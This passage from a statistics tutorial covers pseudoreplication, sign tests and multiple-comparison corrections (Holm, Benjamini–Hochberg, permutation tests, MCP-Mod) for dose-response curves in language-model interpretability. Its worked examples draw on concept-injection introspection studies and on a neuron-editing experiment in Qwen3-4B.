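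The 48 refusal curves in Zhang's study have the same problem. The six curves from each seed use the same instructions, so a test across seeds should count eight repetitions rather than 48. Zhang gives a similar warning about 256 measurements that come from only 32 prompts.

### Tests on one number per seed

To avoid pseudoreplication, the researcher can reduce each seed's curve to one number, such as its slope, and test those numbers. A mixed model can also avoid this problem, but it estimates the variation between seeds poorly when there are only a few.

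A t-test on the slopes uses their sizes and assumes they are roughly normally distributed. This assumption is poor for rank correlations, which cannot exceed 1. For Driver-OMP on humanities questions, the t interval for the mean correlation runs from 0.09 to 1.10, which includes impossible values.

The sign test uses only the direction of each result. If positive and negative slopes are equally likely and the seeds are independent, the probability that all eight are positive is

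(1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.004.

In a one-sided sign test, seven positive slopes out of eight give p = 0.035 (9/256), and six give p = 0.14. Five seeds can reach p < 0.05 only if all five slopes are positive, and four seeds can never reach it. All eight Top-k curves on humanities questions had positive correlations, although only two passed the 0.95 mark. If we treat the seeds as independent, the sign test gives p = 0.004 for a rising trend.

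The same approach works for other shapes if the number computed for each seed is equally likely to be positive or negative when there is no effect. The difference in outcome between two doses fixed in advance meets this condition, but the largest drop anywhere in a seed's curve does not, because noise alone almost always produces some drop. To test for a peak, the researcher can fix three doses in advance, compute the rise from the first to the second and the fall from the second to the third for each seed, and require both to pass the test.

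If all eight seeds give positive slopes, some new seeds may still not, and the upper 95% limit on their share is 31%. If three of eight seeds show a shape, the 95% interval for the true share of seeds that show it runs from about 9% to 76%.

### When only one trained model exists

Most models come from a single training run. Trott names Pythia and OLMo 2 as options for researchers who need several seeds or checkpoints. With only one model, a researcher can still establish an intervention's dose-response curve in that model by repeating the fitting and varying the prompts. This is enough for a developer who wants to know how steering affects a model it is about to release, but it does not show that the curve would be the same after retraining.

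Comparing two models that were each trained once is riskier. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that resampling test prompts cannot reveal retraining variance, because the models stay fixed. It therefore estimates this variance from conditions with several training runs and adds it to the uncertainty of conditions with only one. For a difference between two single runs with the same retraining variance, the standard error is

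√(SE_prompts² + 2σ_S²),

where SE_prompts is the standard error of the difference from resampling prompts. With the 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured, retraining alone gives a 95% margin of about ±12 points. The calculation assumes that the borrowed variance applies to the new models, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos themselves caution that they measured it in only one configuration of one model family.

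Testing several existing models gives broader evidence than testing one, but the models are not a random sample from a population. Leckie and colleagues found that steering could raise the switch rate in all five models they tested, from three families, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to one model. A sign test would treat the five models as independent, although models from the same family often share training data and methods.

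## Searching many layers and strengths: how to correct for multiple comparisons

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer and strength will make an intervention work, so they usually try many combinations and study the best one further. But even if the intervention had no effect anywhere, one combination would score highest by chance and could look promising. Two studies of concept injection from March 2026 show how much this matters.

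### Two grid searches

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open-weight models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. For Qwen3-235B, they tested 15 layers at five strengths, which makes 75 combinations of layer and strength and 61,575 trials. Averaged over strengths, the share of coherent answers in which the model reported an injection ranged from 3.6% at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30.

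The experiment on Llama 3.1 405B covered eight layers and nine strengths, from 3 to 11, but the main results use only strengths 7 to 10. A strength was kept if at least 5% of answers were coherent at every layer and the detection rate reached 25% at the best layer. With these four strengths, the detection rate ranged from 4.3% at layer 70 to 31.7% at layer 30.

When nothing was injected, Qwen reported an injection in none of 30 trials and Llama in none of 50. Lederman and Mahowald also asked the steered models whether *another* model had received an injection, which the models had no information about. At many layers, the models answered yes about as often as when asked about themselves. Later experiments therefore focus on layers and strengths where yes answers about another model were rare.

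In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues tested Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, with 500 concepts. They chose layer 37 and strength 4 because the model most often both reported an injection and named the concept at that setting. They used it for most later experiments, apparently with the same 500 concepts. At this setting the model detected 38% of injections on average and gave no false alarms.

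The best combination of layer and strength depends on the score. In Qwen3-235B, Lederman and Mahowald found the most detections at layer 30 but the most correct concept names at layer 70. Macar and colleagues used layer 75 for the same model.

### How good the best of 75 null cells looks

Suppose an intervention has no effect in any of 75 cells, and the errors are independent. Testing each cell at the 5% level gives 3.75 false positives on average and a 98% chance of at least one. The highest of the 75 estimates will be about 2.4 standard errors above zero on average. If each cell contains 100 yes/no trials and the true accuracy is 50%, the best cell will show about 62% accuracy.

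*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tested a BERT language model with random weights, which cannot have learned anything, and found several combinations of layer and activation direction that correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" brain regions because they had not corrected for the number of regions tested.

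Selection also distorts the shape of a curve. If the true response is the same at five strengths, the highest of the five means will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average, and the other four about 0.3 too low. A plot around the selected strength will show a peak that averages about 1.5 standard errors above the other four means.

Estimates of real effects have the same bias, because random errors usually happened to favour the selected cell. This is called the winner's curse in drug trials, where researchers choose a dose and then report its effect. *Mitigating the Winner's Curse While Controlling Multiplicity* (2026) proposes methods for reducing it.

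### What selection can bias in the two studies

Choosing the best-scoring setting cannot explain the high detection rates. With 821 concepts, the standard error of a layer's detection rate in Qwen is at most about 1.7 points if most answers are coherent, so choosing the best of 15 layers would add no more than about 3 points to the 53.9%. For Gemma, the standard error at the chosen setting is about 1.5 points. Even if Macar and colleagues had compared all 62 layers at four strengths, choosing the best result would have added only about 4 points.

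The detection rates at the worst layers, 3.6% in Qwen and 4.3% in Llama, could reflect only false alarms. Observing no false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 9.5%, and observing none in 50 trials with a rate of up to 5.8%.

The filter on strengths has a larger effect on Llama's results. It excluded strengths 3 to 6 because detection was too low, so the average over the remaining strengths overstates how often the model detects injections across the full range. It also removed the start of the curve, where a threshold might be. A cell could pass with only 5% coherent answers, or about 41 of 821, so its detection rate could have a standard error of 6 points or more.

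Choosing a layer for one model can also bias comparisons with another. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma's base model, before assistant training, reported an injection about as often when there was none (42%) as when there was one (40 to 42% at strengths up to 4). But they tested it at layer 37, which they had chosen for the trained assistant, and the base model might do better at another layer. Testing more concepts would not remove this bias. The similar result for OLMo-3.1-32B, which they tested at three layers, makes the bias less of a concern.

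Selecting features by the shape of their response can produce the very shape that is then reported. Macar and colleagues describe "evidence carriers", features whose activation rises monotonically with injection strength. They searched for features whose activation correlated positively with strength, so the rising curves are partly a product of the search. They also found "gate" features, which are most active without steering and less active when the model is steered in either direction. They selected these by how strongly they promoted the answer "No", so the search is less likely to have produced this shape. Ablating the gates cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, which is better evidence of their role than either curve.

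A sweep can also have a high peak but a weak average. Macar and colleagues removed the direction that drives refusals in five models and measured the gain in detection after subtracting false alarms. OLMo's largest gain at any tested layer and strength was 14.6 points, but its average gain at strength 2 was negligible. Gemma's largest gain was 58.2 points, and its average gain at strength 2 was 32.9 points.

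Some selection works against the researchers' own conclusion. To check for a general tendency to say yes, Lederman and Mahowald used the ten concepts with the highest detection rates in each model, which should be the most likely to reveal one. Of 18 unrelated questions that Qwen normally answered with no, steering raised the yes rate substantially on only one, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?" (Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected concept were "apple".)

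Even after correcting for selection, the explanation given for an effect can be wrong. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took the gap in detection between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. They later found that longer prompts about the model itself also lowered detection in early layers, so prompt length could explain much of the gap.

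### Select on one set of prompts and estimate on another

The simplest remedy is to split the data:

1. Before looking at any results, divide the prompts or concepts at random into two sets.
2. Compute every cell on the first set and choose the best.
3. Estimate the effect in that cell, and the curve around it, on the second set.

The errors in the second set did not influence the choice, so the new estimate is not inflated. Splitting the data into two equal sets makes its standard error 1.4 times as large as it would be with all the data.

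The second set must contain new units of replication. Lederman and Mahowald ran four more repetitions in eight selected cells, but with the same concepts. Repeating the cells guards against noise from sampling answers but not against selecting a cell that happens to suit those concepts, though that risk is small with 821 concepts.

The second set also stops being new data once it influences a choice. Macar and colleagues trained a vector that makes Gemma report injections more readily, using 400 concepts, and tested it on 100 others. They report a gain of 74.7 points at the best layer, but they chose that layer using the 100 test concepts. The standard error is at most about 5 points, so even a search through all 62 layers would inflate the gain by no more than about 12 points. Most of the gain is therefore real, but choosing the layer on the 400 training concepts would have avoided this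 inflation.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

A researcher who reports every layer with an effect, rather than only the best one, needs to correct the p-values. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction limits it to 5% by testing each of M hypotheses at 0.05/M. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends this correction for searches through many components, along with reporting the uncorrected estimates beside the corrected intervals so readers can see the effect of selection. Holm's method, introduced earlier for pairs of doses on a plateau, gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni.

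The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) notes that controlling this rate is less strict and suits exploratory work. The Benjamini–Hochberg method does so as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i/M.
3. Find the largest i that passes and reject that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values.

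Here are eight invented p-values, one for each layer in a sweep:

| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Adjusted p-value (Benjamini–Hochberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 | 0.028 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 | 0.055 |
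| 7 | 0.440 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 | 0.503 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 0.800 |

Six p-values are below 0.05. Bonferroni keeps one of them, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg five. The third p-value, 0.020, is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg limit, but it still counts because the fifth passes. The adjusted values come from a formula in *Incoherent Values?* (2026),

q₍ᵢ₎ = min over j ≥ i of M × p₍ⱼ₎ / j,

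and the researcher rejects every hypothesis with an adjusted value below 0.05.

In Lederman and Mahowald's study, the choice between the Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections changes the result at one layer. They compared steering that continued while Qwen wrote its answer with steering that stopped at the end of the prompt, and tested at each of 15 layers whether the answers mentioned the concept equally often. Nine layers had p < 0.001, layer 45 had p = 0.026, and the other five had p > 0.20. After nine rejections, Holm's limit is 0.05/6, or 0.008, so the difference at layer 45 is not significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.033, so the difference is significant under that correction. Both corrections support the conclusion that continued steering at later layers increases mentions of the concept.

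Correction also resolves the doubtful result at layer 12 in the smaller Llama sweep by Hahami and colleagues. If each mean has a standard error of 1 point, Bartholomew's test gives p-values below 0.001 at layers 0, 4 and 8, 0.029 at layer 12, and much larger values at the other four layers. Layer 12 would need a p-value of at most 0.01 under Holm or 0.025 under Benjamini–Hochberg, so it is not significant under either correction.

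The researcher also has to decide which tests to correct together. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups them by the claim they support. Its main claims rest on 16 combinations of method, model and dataset, of which seven were significant before Holm's correction and six after. Leckie and colleagues applied Benjamini–Hochberg across layers, separately for each model. This suits claims about individual models but does not control the share of false discoveries across all the models together.

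### A permutation test for correlated cells

Neighbouring cells in a grid often give similar results, because the researcher uses the same concepts in each and adjacent layers process similar signals. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under such correlation but can be stricter than necessary. Benjamini–Hochberg is valid for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation.

A max-statistic permutation test takes the correlation from the data. To test for a rising trend at any of 15 layers, the researcher can proceed as follows:

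1. For each concept, compute the slope of the response against strength at every layer, which gives a row of 15 slopes.
2. At each layer, divide the mean slope by its standard error across concepts.
3. Flip the signs of all 15 slopes for a random half or so of the concepts, choosing by a coin toss for each concept.
4. Recompute the 15 ratios and record the largest.
5. Repeat several thousand times. The corrected p-value for a layer is the share of repetitions in which the largest ratio is at least as high as that layer's original one.

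Flipping the sign of every slope in a concept's row preserves the correlations between layers. The test assumes that without a trend, positive and negative slopes of the same size are equally likely. It treats the concept as the unit of replication, so ten concepts give only 1,024 sign patterns, while 821 give too many to enumerate.

The gain in power can be large. With 75 independent cells, an estimate has to be about 3.2 standard errors above zero to pass a one-sided test. If every pair of cells were correlated at 0.5, this cutoff would fall to about 3.0, and at 0.9 it would fall to about 2.3.

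### Testing an effect, its direction and its shape in order

A claim that a response rises and then levels off contains several simpler claims. Testing them in a fixed order avoids dividing the 5% between them:

1. **Any effect.** The null hypothesis is that the response is the same at every dose.
2. **Direction.** The null hypothesis is that the response does not rise between two doses fixed in advance.
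3. **Threshold or plateau.** The null hypothesis is the one for that claim, for instance that two doses on the supposed plateau differ by at least the equivalence margin.

The researcher tests the null hypotheses in a fixed order, each at the 5% level, and stops at the first one that is not rejected. As in Williams's test for the smallest effective dose, the fixed order keeps the risk of a false claim at 5%.

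This is a special case of closed testing, in which the researcher tests each null hypothesis alone and in every combination with the others, and rejects one only if every combination that contains it is rejected at the 5% level. Any false rejection would require rejecting the combination of all the true null hypotheses, so the family-wise error rate stays at or below 5%. If the third step includes both a threshold and a plateau, the closed version of Bonferroni is Holm's method, which rejects the null hypothesis with the smaller p-value if that p-value is at most 0.025, and then rejects the other if its p-value is at most 0.05.

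Suppose the invented seven-dose sweep on subject–verb agreement had 5,000 separate questions per dose. We can then easily reject a flat curve, and the rise of 9.7 points from dose 0 to dose 5 is ten times its standard error. With a margin of 2 points, the equivalence test for doses 5 and 10 gives p = 0.02, so all three steps succeed.

This result holds only if the researcher named doses 5 and 10 in advance. If they noticed the flat stretch in the table and then tested it, they in effect searched six neighbouring pairs. The p-value would then need to be at most 0.008, and the plateau would not pass.

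### Choosing a shape after seeing the plot

Choosing a test after looking at the plot adds uncounted comparisons. Suppose a researcher is ready to report a rise, a fall, a peak or a dip, whichever the plot suggests, and the published paper will mention only the test that passed. If each pattern has its own one-sided 5% test, based on a linear or a quadratic contrast, and the doses are evenly spaced, at least one test will be significant 19% of the time when the true curve is flat.

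Drug trials have a well-developed remedy called MCP-Mod (multiple comparison procedure and modelling). *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024) describes its two steps and notes that the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration recognise it for dose-finding studies. Before the trial, researchers list a few candidate shapes. The first step tests whether the response is flat, using one contrast per shape. If the test rejects a flat response, the second step fits the candidate curves and often averages them.

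*Futility analyses for the MCP-Mod methodology based on longitudinal models* (2024) gives the statistic for candidate shape m:

Tₘ = cₘ′μ̂ / √(cₘ′Scₘ),

where μ̂ is the list of estimated means, S contains their variances and covariances, and cₘ is the list of weights best suited to detecting that shape. If the standard errors are equal and independent, the weights are the expected responses minus their average. The researcher compares the largest Tₘ with a critical value that allows for the correlations between the contrasts.

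Applied to layer 12 of the smaller Llama sweep, again with an assumed standard error of 1 point, three candidate shapes give:

| Candidate shape | Expected pattern at strengths 1 to 5 | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.21 |
| Emax with ED₅₀ = 1 | 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80, 0.83 | 2.11 |
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2.07 |

The critical value is about 1.9, compared with 1.64 for a single shape chosen in advance and 2.1 for three independent contrasts. Testing three shapes raises the critical value only a little here because all of them rise and their contrasts are highly correlated. The p-value is about 0.02 after correcting for the three shapes but not for the other seven layers.

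All three statistics exceed the critical value, which is evidence for a rise rather than a flat line but doesn't distinguish a straight line from a curve that levels off or accelerates. The method can also miss a shape that no candidate resembles. Strong steering often breaks the model, so the candidates for a steering sweep should usually include a curve that rises and then falls.

### Doses and directions fixed in advance

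Huang and Liu (2026) wrote down their doses and expected results before running one of the experiments in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. They asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and changed the activation of either a neuron in layer 29 or one in layer 34. They predicted that raising the first would favour 17 over 23, that raising the second would do the opposite, and that lowering either would reverse its effect. Each dose was a quarter of the median difference in activation between earlier prompts with a range of 1 to 30 and matching prompts with a range of 1 to 35. They counted a change in the log-odds of 17 over 23 only if it was larger than 0.05.

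Twelve of the 18 prompts had influenced the choice of neurons, and six were new.

| Neuron | Prompts | Results as predicted | Mean size of change | Same for a control neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 29 | 12 earlier | 24 of 24 | 0.636 | 0.060 |
| Layer 29 | 6 new | 10 of 12 | 0.533 | 0.065 |
| Layer 34 | 12 earlier | 24 of 24 | 0.317 | 0.007 |
| Layer 34 | 6 new | 12 of 12 | 0.357 | 0.004 |

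Of the 72 results, 70 matched the predictions, including 22 of 24 on the new prompts. The other two were too small to count. Huang and Liu kept the predictions in a dated internal record rather than registering them publicly.

The 72 results are not independent. If a neuron's effect is smooth, small doses in opposite directions will usually have opposite effects, so the second prediction for each prompt adds little. If we count each new prompt once, a one-sided sign test gives p = 0.016 for the neuron in layer 34, where all six prompts agreed, and p = 0.11 for layer 29, where five of six agreed.

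The comparison with the control neurons, whose doses were set to change the residual stream by the same amount, is more convincing. The layer 29 control also moved the log-odds in the predicted direction at 20 of 36 doses, so direction alone does not distinguish the chosen neuron, but the chosen neuron's effects on the new prompts were eight times as large. The experiment used only one dose size in each direction, so it tests the direction of the effect but not the shape of the dose-response curve.

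Huang and Liu then searched the same results for a change in the model's favourite number. They found one among 199 measured conditions, a switch from 17 to 15, and label it as a selected example. On that prompt, the log-odds of 17 over 15 were only 0.39 before the edit, compared with a median of 19.8 across the 18 prompts, so a small change was enough to switch the answer. When they repeated the edit on a new prompt at a 5% higher dose, the log-odds of 7 over 5 as the second digit fell from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed 17. Of twelve further wordings they wrote in advance, only one met their conditions for the experiment, and its answer also stayed 17.
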